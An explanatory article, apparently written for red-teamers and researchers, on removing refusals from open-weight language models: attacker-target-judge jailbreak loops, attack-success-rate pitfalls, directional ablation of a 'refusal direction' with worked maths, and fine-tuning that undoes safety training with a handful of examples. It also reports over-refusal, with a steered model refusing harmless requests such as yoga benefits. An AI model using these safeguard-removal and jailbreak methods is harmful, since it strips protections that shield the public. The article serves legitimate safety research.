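# Removing refusals from open-weight language models for red-teaming

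## Why would a red team want a model that does not refuse?

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system under controlled conditions to find its weaknesses before someone with worse intentions does. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 129 papers, distinguishes it from hacking because the tester manipulates a model to uncover harmful behaviour and the findings are used to improve defences. When the system is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the attack is usually a piece of text. A prompt that gets a model past its safety measures is called a jailbreak.

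Red teams now often use one language model to write attacks on another. But most capable models are trained to decline harmful requests, and a request for a prompt that will trick a chatbot into misbehaving looks a lot like a harmful request. Many models therefore decline to help with the test. A red team can then look for a model that never learned to refuse, or remove the refusals from one that did.

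### Open weights and refusal training

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a short program that uses them to predict text one fragment at a time. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models on their own servers and sell access to the models. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen models.

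Users who download a model have control that paying customers of a closed model lack. They can switch off any filter the developer supplied with the downloaded model, train it further, or edit its weights directly. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on open-weight AI, describes the core of the governance problem as the fact that users can get round a released model's built-in safeguards and nobody can recall it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in an update issued under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

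Models learn to refuse late in their training. Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next fragment across an enormous body of text. The pretrained model will continue almost any text, harmful or not. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, and *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) places safety training in this stage. Developers use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on example requests paired with the answers they want (for a harmful request, a refusal). They also use preference tuning, in which people or other models compare candidate answers and the training makes the preferred kind more likely.

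*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) draws on earlier studies to describe safety training as creating competing objectives rather than hard constraints. The same weights carry a tendency to help and a tendency to decline, and the wording of a request can affect which one prevails. A model can therefore err by answering a harmful request, which is the error jailbreaks exploit, or by refusing a harmless one, which Lin and colleagues call "overkill". An example of overkill is refusing to explain how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Writing attacks for a red team falls somewhere between these cases, because the purpose is legitimate but the text would serve an attacker just as well, and a model has little besides the wording to judge by.

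### The loop of attacker, target and judge

The idea of testing one language model with another goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022). Until then, people had mostly written test cases by hand, which was expensive and limited their number and variety. Perez and colleagues, at DeepMind, had a language model write questions for a chatbot built on the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher, and used a classifier to pick out the offensive replies. Of half a million generated questions, 3.7% (18,444) drew offensive replies. When they used reinforcement learning to reward questions that drew such replies, the rate rose above 40%, but the questions became less varied, and 78% of them contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

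Refusal was not an obstacle in that experiment. Gopher itself, a plain pretrained model, wrote the questions, and its prompt was only the opening of a list of questions to ask someone.

Later systems feed the results back to the question-writer. The best known is PAIR, from *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023). An attacker model writes adversarial prompts, a target model answers them, and a judge classifies each answer as a success or failure for the attacker. The judge can be another language model or a simpler classifier.

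Suppose a bookshop runs a chatbot that must never give away the ending of a detective novel, and a tester wants to know how hard it is to make the chatbot break that rule.

1. The attacker receives the goal (get the chatbot to name the murderer) and writes a first prompt, perhaps simply asking who did it.
2. The chatbot, as the target, replies that it does not discuss endings.
3. The judge reads the prompt and the reply and returns a score of 0.
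4. The prompt, the reply and the score go back to the attacker, which writes another prompt in light of them, perhaps a request for book-club questions about the last chapter.

If the next reply names the murderer, the judge returns a 1 and the loop stops. Otherwise, it continues until it reaches its limit. Chao and colleagues ran thirty of these conversations in parallel for each harmful behaviour, with at most three rounds per conversation, so each behaviour took at most 90 queries. An older method, which searches for strings of characters that get past the target's refusals, took about 256,000.

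The judge deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Chao and colleagues tested six judges on 100 prompt-and-answer pairs that three human experts had labelled. GPT-4 agreed with the human majority 88% of the time, but the researchers chose Llama Guard, an open classifier, partly because anyone could rerun the experiment with it and partly because its false-alarm rate was only 7%. Llama Guard also missed 47% of the answers that the humans counted as jailbreaks, so the published success rates are more likely too low than too high.

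### What an attack success rate counts

The usual summary of such a test is the attack success rate, the share of test behaviours for which the target gives a harmful answer at a stated number of attempts. The number of attempts matters a lot, but studies often leave it out.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name itself misleads. It suggests the fraction of attacks that succeed, whereas what researchers normally report is the fraction of goals that they reached, however many attacks each goal took. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and attempts are independent, then the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

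$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

When $p$ is 1%, the chance of at least one success against the same target is about 10% with 10 attempts, 22% with 25, and 98% with 392.

The number 392 comes from a study of Meta's Llama 2 13B chat model that reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for a rival. Chouldechova and colleagues worked out that the winning method drew 392 answers for each prompt and counted the best of them, while the rival drew only one. They also gave the smaller Llama 2 7B chat model 160 prompts from a different study, with no jailbreak, and sampled fifty answers to each at a setting that makes the output more random. For 83% of the prompts, at least one answer counted as a success. The most effective of the seventeen jailbreak methods in the study that supplied the prompts had scored 88%, under a similar but not identical judge. Some of those prompts were hardly harmful, such as one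 asking for tips on using adult dating apps, which is another reason to distrust the totals.

Judges add their own distortion. If a judge recognises a true success with probability TPR and wrongly flags a failure with probability FPR, then a target whose true success rate is $\alpha$ will show, on average,

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both fail 50% of the time, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. Because the judge makes different mistakes on each model, one appears to fail 60% of the time and the other 46%. Studies also differ in what they count as success. Lin and colleagues note that some researchers count any answer without a stock phrase such as "I am sorry" as compliance, while others ask a language model to read the answer.

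Current attack success rates can be interpreted only alongside the number of attempts allowed. The *International AI Safety Report* found that skilled attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results for prompt injection, a different kind of attack that hides instructions in material the model reads while doing a task. On one benchmark, the success rate was 0.1% at one attempt, 0.7% at ten and 1.0% at fifteen. For most models from other developers, the rate on the same benchmark was between 24% and 53% at fifteen attempts.

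### When the attacker declines

All of this assumes that the attacker model is willing to write the attacks. In preliminary experiments for *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley found that GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write them. That figure comes from one independent researcher testing one older model with one style of request, so the exact number should not carry much weight. The effect of refusals on the results matters more. When the attacker refuses, the target receives no attack that round, and a careless tally can count the round as one in which the target resisted.

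An attacker model's refusals can make a target look much safer than it is. If each attack has a 10% chance of breaking the target, twenty attacks would break it at least once with probability 88%. But if the attacker refuses 85% of the time, only three of the twenty turns contain an attack, and the probability drops to 27%, about a third of what it should be. In the main *ADVERSA* study, Owiredu-Ashley used an attacker fine-tuned to stop refusing, and it still refused three times across fifteen conversations. All three refusals came in conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so part of that model's apparent resistance was due to the attacker's refusals.

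Early studies typically used attackers with minimal safety tuning, such as the open-weight models Vicuna-13B and Mixtral 8x7B, because safety-trained models tend to refuse to take part, according to *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025). In PAIR, for example, Chao and colleagues used Mixtral for their main results. When they compared attackers against a single target, GPT-3.5 did worst despite being the largest, with a 69% success rate compared with 78% for Vicuna and 88% for Mixtral. They suggested that this was due to GPT-3.5's safety training and to open models being easier to get to write in the format that the loop needs, but the comparison cannot separate these two causes.

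The workaround limited the attacker's skill to that of whatever models happened to have weak safety training, while the targets kept improving. Panfilov and colleagues tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs and report that success rises with the attacker's general capability and falls sharply once the target is more capable than the attacker. When a strong target withstands attacks from Vicuna-13B, its developer learns little about what a better attacker could do.

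### Ways to a willing attacker

A red team that wants both skill and willingness has several options.

- **Ablation** edits the model itself: researchers find a direction in its activations (the lists of numbers it computes internally as it processes text) that drives refusal, and remove it.
- **Fine-tuning** trains the model further on examples of compliance until it rarely refuses.
- **Persona prompting** leaves the weights alone and assigns the model a role, such as that of a professional red-teamer, in its prompt; *AutoRed* (2025) makes a related use of personas, to guide a model towards more varied attacks.
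- **A helpful-only model** is a developer's internal version, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse.
- **Training for the task** teaches a model to write attacks as a skill, and *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) starts from an ordinary safety-trained model, which becomes better at attacks even for goals absent from its training.

Helpful-only models are the cleanest of these, since there is little or nothing to remove. Anthropic describes its own as a version of the model made during training that "does not include any safeguards", and elsewhere, more cautiously, as a variant "with reduced harmlessness training". The company uses it where refusals would hide what it wants to measure. In one test for Claude Mythos 5.1, which shares its weights with Fable 5.1, the model had to run a simulated social-media influence campaign. The fully trained version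 refused, while the helpful-only version scored a median of 29.5 out of 32 in one scenario and 28.5 in the other. A red team with only the released version would have recorded a refusal and learned nothing about how well the model could run such a campaign.

Zhao and Dong (2025) write in *Jinx* that leading AI companies widely use helpful-only models for red-teaming and for checking alignment, but that the research community does not have them. Removing refusals from an open-weight model is useful in practice because it lets outside researchers, most of whom lack a helpful-only model, approximate one.

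If a small change can stop a safety-trained model from refusing, it is unclear how much the training altered beyond the model's readiness to refuse. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the research group FAR.AI, offers a way to measure this. It defines the safety gap as the difference between what training leads an open-weight model to refuse and what the model can do once someone removes the safeguards. In tests on Llama 3 models, the dangerous capabilities exposed by removing safeguards grew with model size.

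A model that will write any attack for a red team will also write it for anyone else who has a copy, and copies are easy to find. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that one hosting platform had more than 6,500 models with tags indicating removed safeguards in July 2026. Whether the gain to testing justifies adding to that supply depends on how much better these models are as attackers, and on how much harm they enable that their users could not have done without them.

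## How does removing one direction inside a model stop it refusing?

Ablation works because, in many chat models, one direction in the activations separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and a model that can no longer represent that direction rarely refuses. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues reported this in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). Most later work on ablation either builds on this finding or disputes that refusal depends on a single direction.

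### Activations as vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and holds a list of numbers for each one. Each list starts as a fixed code for its token. Each layer of the model computes changes from the lists and adds them back in. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token. The lists at each stage are called the model's activations.

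A list of two numbers describes an arrow on squared paper. The arrow for (2, 4) runs two squares across and four up. Mathematicians call such a list a vector, and the same arithmetic applies when the list has several thousand numbers, as it does in most chat models.

Researchers who study the insides of models often assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space. The further an activation extends along the direction, the more strongly it expresses the concept. They measure this distance by multiplying each number in the activation by the matching number in a vector of length one that points in the direction, then adding up the products. The total is the activation's component along that direction.

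### The difference between two averages

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and recorded its activations after it had read the request but before it began to reply. They averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other:

$$\mathbf r=\boldsymbol\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\boldsymbol\mu_{\text{harmless}}.$$

Topic, length and phrasing vary within both groups, so averaging cancels much of their effect. This leaves mostly what the harmful requests share and the harmless ones lack.

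Suppose that activations had only two numbers, with a harmful average of (4, 5) and a harmless average of (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the arrow of length one in the same direction is (0.6, 0.8). Now take a new request whose activation is (2, 4). Its component along the direction is

$$2\times0.6+4\times0.8=4.4.$$

The part of the activation that lies along the direction is therefore 4.4 × (0.6, 0.8), or (2.64, 3.52). Taking that away leaves (−0.64, 0.48), whose component along the direction is zero. Written generally, with $\hat{\mathbf r}$ for the arrow of length one, ablation replaces each activation $\mathbf x$ with

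$$\mathbf x'=\mathbf x-(\hat{\mathbf r}\cdot\mathbf x)\,\hat{\mathbf r}.$$

The same step sends both averages to a single point, (0.16, −0.12). They differed only in their component along the removed direction, which was 6.4 for the harmful average and 1.4 for the harmless one. Later layers can therefore no longer distinguish the average harmful request from the average harmless one. The example exaggerates the loss, because removing one of two directions discards half of what the activation could express, while removing one of several thousand leaves almost all of it.

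The reverse operation adds the whole difference to an activation. Adding (3, 4) to the harmless average (1, 1) gives (4, 5), the harmful average.

Subtracting the whole difference also suppresses refusal, but it is cruder than ablation because it moves every activation by the same amount, regardless of how much of the direction the activation contained. It would move the harmful average to (1, 1), as intended, but it would also move the harmless average to (−2, −3), far from where ordinary requests fall. Arditi and colleagues found the two operations about equally good at stopping refusals on Llama 3 8B. But fixed subtraction raised the model's error in predicting its own ordinary answers from 0.195 to 0.441, while ablation raised it only to 0.213.

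Anyone who has the weights can make the ablation permanent by editing the matrices that write to the activations so that their output has no component along the direction. The resulting abliterated model behaves just as the original does under ablation.

### Results in thirteen models

Arditi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 13 open-weight chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Each model had many candidate directions because the averages differ from layer to layer. The researchers used a second small set of instructions to choose one candidate per model, then tested it on requests they had not used to choose it.

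Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. After ablation, they refused less often and gave more unsafe answers. In Llama 3 8B, the share of answers containing a stock refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that a separate classifier judged safe fell from 97% to 15%. When asked for a defamatory article claiming that a US president was addicted to heroin, the original model refused, while the ablated model wrote the article.

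The gap between 1% and 15% shows that a model can stop refusing and still give harmless answers. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, for example, an ablated Gemma 7B gave a recipe based on baking soda, citric acid and Epsom salt, which are roughly the ingredients of a bath bomb.

Results varied more between models on a second benchmark, which had 159 harmful behaviours and used one answer to each. Ablation raised the attack success rate for three Qwen models from under 10% to between 78% and 84%. For the three Llama 2 models, the rate reached only 23%, 7% and 4%, in order of increasing size. These models normally run with a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the user's request, and Llama 2's tells the model to avoid harmful content. Without it, the Llama 2 rates were 80%, 61% and 63%. The prompt's wording alone does not explain the difference between the Qwen and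 Llama 2 models, because Qwen models given Llama 2's system prompt still answered more than 75% of the harmful requests. After ablation, Llama 2 could still refuse when its system prompt told it to avoid harmful content.

Other abilities changed little. Llama 3 70B went from 79.9 to 79.8 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and from 91.2 to 90.8 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Across the 13 models, the average loss on such tests was below 1%. The exception was TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Scores on it fell in every model, by between 1.0 and 5.9 points, and later studies have found further drawbacks.

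Adding the direction had the opposite effect, making models refuse harmless instructions they normally answered. Gemma 7B refused to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". It also refused to list some present continuous verbs, on the grounds that this would be illegal and unethical.

### From correlation to cause

A direction can separate harmful and harmless requests without affecting how the model responds to them. Harmful requests probably mention weapons more often than harmless ones, so a direction that tracked words for weapons would separate the groups fairly well. To find out whether refusal depends on a direction, a researcher has to change the component of the model's activations along it and see whether refusals change.

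Ablation tests whether the model needs the direction to refuse. The benchmark scores largely rule out the possibility that the model stops refusing only because it is too damaged to write coherently. Ablation stops harmful requests from triggering phrases such as "I cannot", but the model can still write them. When Arditi and colleagues asked the ablated Llama 3 8B to repeat a standard refusal sentence, it did so without difficulty.

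Adding the direction tests whether it is enough to produce a refusal where there would otherwise be none. Any large change to the model's activations might disrupt the model, but a disrupted model would be unlikely to respond with a fluent refusal and an invented danger. Removal and addition have different weaknesses, so an alternative explanation for one result tends not to explain the other. For example, general damage to the model could explain missing refusals but not new ones.

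A third experiment examined how a jailbreak prompt affects the same direction. Some jailbreaks append a string of apparent nonsense to a harmful request. Arditi and colleagues took one such string that worked on Qwen 1.8B and compared its effect on 128 harmful instructions with that of random strings of the same length. The component along the refusal direction stayed high with the random strings, but the jailbreak string lowered it to about the level of harmless requests. The researchers traced part of the change to eight attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another. These heads normally drew on the harmful instruction, but they drew on the jailbreak string when it was present. The experiment covered only one string and one small model, but it shows that text alone can lower the same component that the researchers had lowered by intervening directly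 in the model.

The experiments give less evidence about what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues named the "refusal direction" for what it does, and allow that it may represent something like harm or danger. They also examined four base models, which are pretrained but have had no refusal training. In these models, harmful requests produced activations that pointed along the chat model's refusal direction, and harmless ones did not. Refusal training seems to have attached a new response to a distinction the models had already learned in pretraining. According to a summary in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, later work found that models encode the harmfulness of a request separately from refusal.

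The experiments do not show that this is the only direction with these effects. If refusal depends on several directions, removing any one of them could stop it, so each could pass the ablation test. More than one direction may also trigger a refusal when added, so the addition test does not rule out others either.

### What zero means

Ablation sets the component along the refusal direction to zero. This makes sense only if zero corresponds to not refusing, but in the worked example the average activation on harmless requests had a component of 1.4. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) argue in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* that typical activations in real models also often lie far from zero, and that the usual level of a behaviour is seldom zero. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and in their account the constant is the component's level on harmless requests.

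Their correction removes the component and then puts back the amount that the harmless average has:

$$\mathbf x'=\mathbf x-(\hat{\mathbf r}\cdot\mathbf x)\,\hat{\mathbf r}+(\hat{\mathbf r}\cdot\boldsymbol\mu_{\text{harmless}})\,\hat{\mathbf r}.$$

In the example, the activation (2, 4) now moves to (0.2, 1.6) instead of (−0.64, 0.48), and its component along the direction is 1.4. The harmless average stays at (1, 1), so the edit doesn't change the activation of a typical harmless request.

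The small losses in Arditi and colleagues' benchmarks suggest that the correction makes little practical difference in many models. But it was essential in one of the ten models that Marshall and colleagues tested, Hermes Eagle, which is a recurrent network, a different design from the transformers behind most chatbots. After plain ablation, the model produced only strings of digits and punctuation. With the corrected version, it wrote coherent text and did not refuse.

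The correction also lets a researcher set the level of refusal, as well as remove it, by adding back a multiple of $\mathbf r$. Whatever the prompt, a multiple of zero should give the behaviour typical of harmless requests, and a multiple of one the behaviour typical of harmful requests. Control was good but not perfect, and it worked best when the researchers used multiples slightly beyond those two values. They suggest that the measured direction may be somewhat inaccurate, or that ablation does not erase all the relevant information. A more sophisticated erasure method did not improve the results and often made them worse.

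All of this concerns the position of "not refusing" along the direction. Marshall and colleagues still work with one direction per model.

### The case for several directions

The most direct challenge comes from Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They started with a random direction instead of averaging activations, and adjusted it step by step until ablating it made the model answer harmful requests but barely changed its answers to harmless ones, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests.

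Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of such directions. On paper, two arrows at right angles mark out a wedge containing every mixture of the two that uses only positive amounts. A cone is the equivalent shape in more dimensions. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, and confirmed the effect by drawing 256 directions at random from each cone. A cone contains infinitely many directions, so this evidence suggests that refusal has no single direction. As the number of dimensions rose, however, the weakest directions in a cone became much less effective, especially in smaller models. One plausible reason is that smaller models have less room for such directions. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model uses 1,536 numbers per activation, while the 14-billion one uses 5,120.

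Two directions at right angles might still be parts of the same mechanism. Wollschläger and colleagues observed that removing one at an early layer changed what later layers received, and those layers then produced less of the other. They therefore set a stricter condition, representational independence, which requires that removing either direction leave the expression of the other unchanged at every layer they checked. Several directions met this condition and still suppressed refusal, although each new one was weaker than the last.

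Removing more of these independent directions together from Gemma 2 2B raised the attack success rate with each addition. Removing several mean-difference directions from different layers brought no such gain, which suggests that the independent directions capture different contributions to refusal. However, it took four of them to outperform the single direction that Arditi and colleagues' method gives. This is consistent with refusal having several contributing parts, most of which are already included in the difference between the averages.

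Optimisation may find a direction that changes refusal when a researcher manipulates it but that the model doesn't use when it processes ordinary text. To test one of their independent directions for this, Wollschläger and colleagues searched for nonsense strings that would weaken that direction in the model's activations. They reported that the strings they found broke the model's refusals 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction did, so text can influence at least that direction. They also acknowledge that training all their directions towards the same target answers may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

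Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a different method in *SOM Directions are Better than One*. A single average poorly summarises an irregularly shaped cloud of points, so they used a self-organising map, an established technique that spreads a grid of reference points over such a cloud. This gave them 16 reference points for harmful requests. Subtracting the average for harmless requests from each gave 16 directions. They then searched for the combinations of two to seven directions that worked best.

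The best combination beat the single direction on all eight models tested. The attack success rate rose from 15% to 88% for Llama 3 8B and from 39% to 96% for Gemma 2 9B. For Qwen 2.5 3B, where the single direction already reached 88%, it rose by six percentage points.

These figures make the case for extra dimensions look stronger than it is. The search chose combinations of directions for their attack success, while the single direction they were compared with was just the difference between two averages. Most of the improvement in Llama 3 8B also came with only two directions, which reached 82%, and going from two to seven added only six points. Refusal may have a second important dimension, or the single direction may have been a poor one. There is some reason to suspect the latter. Arditi and colleagues' classifier judged 85% of the answers from their ablated Llama 3 8B unsafe, which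 is far more than 15%, although the benchmark and the judge were different. Piras and colleagues also got zero for Llama 2 7B and could not reproduce the earlier result of 23%. Llama 2 7B is their best evidence for several dimensions, since its rate climbed from 8% with two directions to 59% with seven.

The directions that Piras and colleagues found were not at right angles to each other, and many were similar to each other and to the single direction. They take this to mean that refusal occupies a curved region, which several similar directions cover better than one, and they criticise Wollschläger and colleagues for requiring right angles. Researchers who reject the single direction therefore disagree about what should replace it.

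In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied how the activations of Llama 3 8B shift when safety training teaches it to refuse jailbreaks. They found that one dominant direction governed refusal. Smaller directions, at right angles to it, corresponded to features such as hypothetical narrative and role-play, and these strengthened or weakened the dominant one. On this account, the representation has many dimensions, but most of them affect refusal through a single one.

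### Many directions, one control

A model can represent refusal in several dimensions and still have one control for it. Suppose activations have three numbers, and the model refuses whenever the first is high enough. Requests about fraud push the activation along (0.6, 0.8, 0), and requests about hate speech push it along (0.6, 0, 0.8). These directions are different, but adding five units of either raises the first number by 3, so both cause refusal, and so does any positive mixture of them. A researcher who searched for directions that cause refusal would find a cone of them.

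Ablating the fraud direction changes a hate-speech request's activation from (0.6, 0, 0.8) to (0.384, −0.288, 0.8). The first number drops by only about a third, so the model may well still refuse. Ablating the average of the two directions instead leaves (0, −0.4, 0.4). The first number also becomes zero for the fraud request, so ablating one direction is enough to stop both kinds of refusal, provided that it reflects both.

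Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, found much the same pattern in real models. They computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, requests for professional advice, questions too vague to answer and questions that treat the model as a person. They compared the directions on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. In Gemma 2 9B, two directions typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to 0.

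Adding any of the 11 directions still had nearly the same effect. Refusals of both harmful and harmless requests rose, and at full strength both came close to 100% in most cases. Directions that push refusal rates that high will look alike even if they work differently, so the results at lower strengths matter more. At those strengths, the directions again followed the same overall trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, although those from refusals unrelated to safety took effect a little more gradually.

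The directions did differ in how they made the model refuse. A direction from questions that treat the model as a person made it stress that it was not human, and a direction from incomplete questions made it briefly express confusion. Joad and colleagues traced this to a core of internal features shared by all 11 kinds of refusal, plus a larger number of features specific to a style or subject. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports a similar result for two broad types of refusal. Adding a direction from refusals due to missing knowledge made models cite their ignorance, while adding one from safety refusals made them cite safety.

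The directions differed in how much refusal they removed when ablated. Joad and colleagues pooled harmful prompts that the unmodified models had refused, and counted how many each model answered after ablation. Gemma 2 9B answered at most 14% of them when a direction from a single category was ablated, and fewer than 5% for most such directions. It answered 81% when the ablated direction was computed from a mixture of all 11 categories. Ablating the mixed direction led Llama 3 8B to answer 70% and an older Qwen 7B model to answer 87%, although a few single-category directions also worked fairly well in the Qwen model. The mixed direction is still a single direction, so these results support the claim that one direction can control refusal, provided the researcher averages over a broad enough range of refusals.

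Joad and colleagues also report that ablating a direction derived from general safety refusals sharply reduced refusals of that type, but got answers to only 2% to 14% of the pooled prompts.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, define the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of dimensions that gives reliable control over it. Up to that number, each extra dimension should make it easier both to cause the behaviour and to suppress it. Beyond it, adding more should make almost no difference. They compared one, two, three and five dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B, and found that refusals produced by safety training had a steering dimensionality of one. Several different directions worked about equally well, which agrees with Wollschläger and colleagues, but using more of them together brought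 little improvement.

Evidence from a related problem supports this explanation. Adding a vector to a model's activations to change another trait, such as its tendency to seek power, can also make the model refuse fewer harmful requests. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) proposes removing the part of the added vector that lies along the refusal direction. In most settings, removing one dimension was enough to bring the attack success rate below that of the unmodified model. Removing more dimensions weakened the intended change without a comparable gain in safety.

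The papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Wollschläger and colleagues' cones are good evidence that many directions can cause refusal, but that does not mean many directions must be removed to stop it. Young (2026) draws the same distinction in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* after reviewing this literature, and adds that removing each further direction also removes some of the model's capacity. The best evidence that removing a second or third direction sometimes helps still comes from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B. Most of the detailed work used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Larger and newer models may differ, and Young finds that the effect of ablation varies considerably between releases.

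### Refusals that ablation leaves behind

Removing one direction works for safety refusals but not for every kind of refusal. Wang and colleagues also tested models whose system prompt told them to decline every request, using harmless questions such as one about nuclear fission and fusion. The replies read much like safety refusals, but ablating the safety direction did little to prevent them. Even five dimensions taken from refusals of harmless questions did not give reliable control. Llama 3.1 8B went on refusing, while Qwen 2.5 3B became incoherent as the researchers removed more dimensions. Both models are small and each test used only 50 prompts, but the contrast with safety refusals was large.

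Joad and colleagues also found that, after they ablated the general safety direction, models still refused between 30% and 50% of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond the models' abilities, or that treated the model as a person.

This may partly explain why Llama 2 kept refusing under its default system prompt in Arditi and colleagues' experiments. If following an instruction to decline uses a different mechanism from recognising a harmful request, removing the refusal direction would not stop the model following the instruction. The explanation is only partly satisfactory, because an instruction to decline only harmful requests did not restore refusals in the two newer models Wang and colleagues tested.

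An abliterated model that a red team uses as an attacker can still refuse for more than one reason. The ablation may have missed some of the safety training, the system prompt may instruct the model to decline, or the task description may omit something it needs. Ablating more directions would be the wrong fix for the last two causes. Counting phrases such as "I cannot" doesn't distinguish among the three.

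## How much further training does it take to undo refusals?

Very little further training can remove refusals. In 2023, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's main models, on ten examples made it answer most of the harmful requests in a test, and cost less than 20 cents. Ablation requires someone to find the refusal direction first, whereas fine-tuning needs only examples of the new behaviour, and the training process determines which weights to change.

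### Why a small update can change the whole answer

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each choice depends on everything before it. The probability of an answer $a$ to a request $u$ is therefore a product:

$$p(a\mid u)=p(a_1\mid u)\times p(a_2\mid u,a_1)\times p(a_3\mid u,a_1,a_2)\times\cdots$$

Most refusals are recognisable from their first few tokens. Suppose a model opens its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 98% of the time and a compliant phrase 2% of the time. It usually follows a refusal with an apology and a compliant phrase with an answer, because such texts normally continue that way. An update that swaps the two probabilities therefore changes the whole reply, even if it barely affects how the model continues from either opening.

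Supervised fine-tuning looks for a change $\Delta\theta$ to the weights $\theta$ that makes the example answers as probable as possible. In other words, it tries to maximise

$$\sum_i \log p(a_i\mid u_i;\,\theta+\Delta\theta).$$

The training pushes hardest on tokens to which the model gave a low probability. If the model gave the correct token a probability of $p$, the push on that token's score is proportional to $1-p$. A compliant opening with a probability of 2% gets a push of 0.98, while a later word with a probability of 95% gets 0.05. Refusal training made compliant openings unlikely, so new examples of compliance affect those openings most strongly.

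The training loss is summed only over the training examples. If none of them includes a refusal, the model can stop refusing without increasing that loss.

### Ten examples, and harmless ones

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested how much further training it takes to undo refusals in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through a paid service, and in the open-weight Llama 2 7B chat model. They gave the models 330 harmful requests from 11 prohibited categories, and GPT-4 scored each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate was the share that scored 5.

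Training on ten harmful examples raised the rate from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to 50.0% for Llama 2. With 100 examples, the rates were 91.8% and 80.0%. None of the test requests appeared in the training data, so both models had generalised beyond the examples. Training Llama 2 on ten examples took only five updates to the weights.

When Qi and colleagues then added 100 refusals to the 100 harmful training examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. This is consistent with refusals disappearing partly because nothing in the training rewards them. But 23.0% is still far above the original 1.8%, so the added refusals did not restore what the developer's much longer safety training had achieved.

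Harmless data weakened refusals too. Training on two ordinary instruction-and-answer datasets raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from about 5% to 32% with one and 24% with the other. Llama 2's rate rose from under 1% to 16% and 12% on the same datasets. Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may forget their safety training as they learn something else, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with it. Safety weakened unevenly across categories, and malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the weaker ones.

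Most refusals survived the harmless training, so a company that fine-tunes a model for customer service will not normally end up with an uncensored one. But the model may become less safe without the company noticing. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) describes a substantially lower refusal rate as a common result of training a model for a specialist field.

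### Low-rank fine-tuning

Qi and colleagues' main experiments on Llama 2 adjusted every weight in the model, which takes a lot of memory when the model is large. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs less memory because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains only a small correction to them.

Picture one of the model's weight matrices as a table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, which makes a million numbers. Low-rank fine-tuning freezes them and learns two thin tables, one of 1,000 by 4 and the other of 4 by 1,000. Multiplying the thin tables together gives a full-sized table of corrections to add to the original, but the training has to find only 8,000 numbers. If the original matrix is $W$ and the thin ones are $B$ and $A$, an input $\mathbf x$ that used to produce $W\mathbf x$ now produces

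$$W\mathbf x+BA\mathbf x.$$

The saving limits the correction, which in this example can move the output along only four directions. That limit matters little if the behaviour depends on few directions, as the ablation experiments suggest refusal does.

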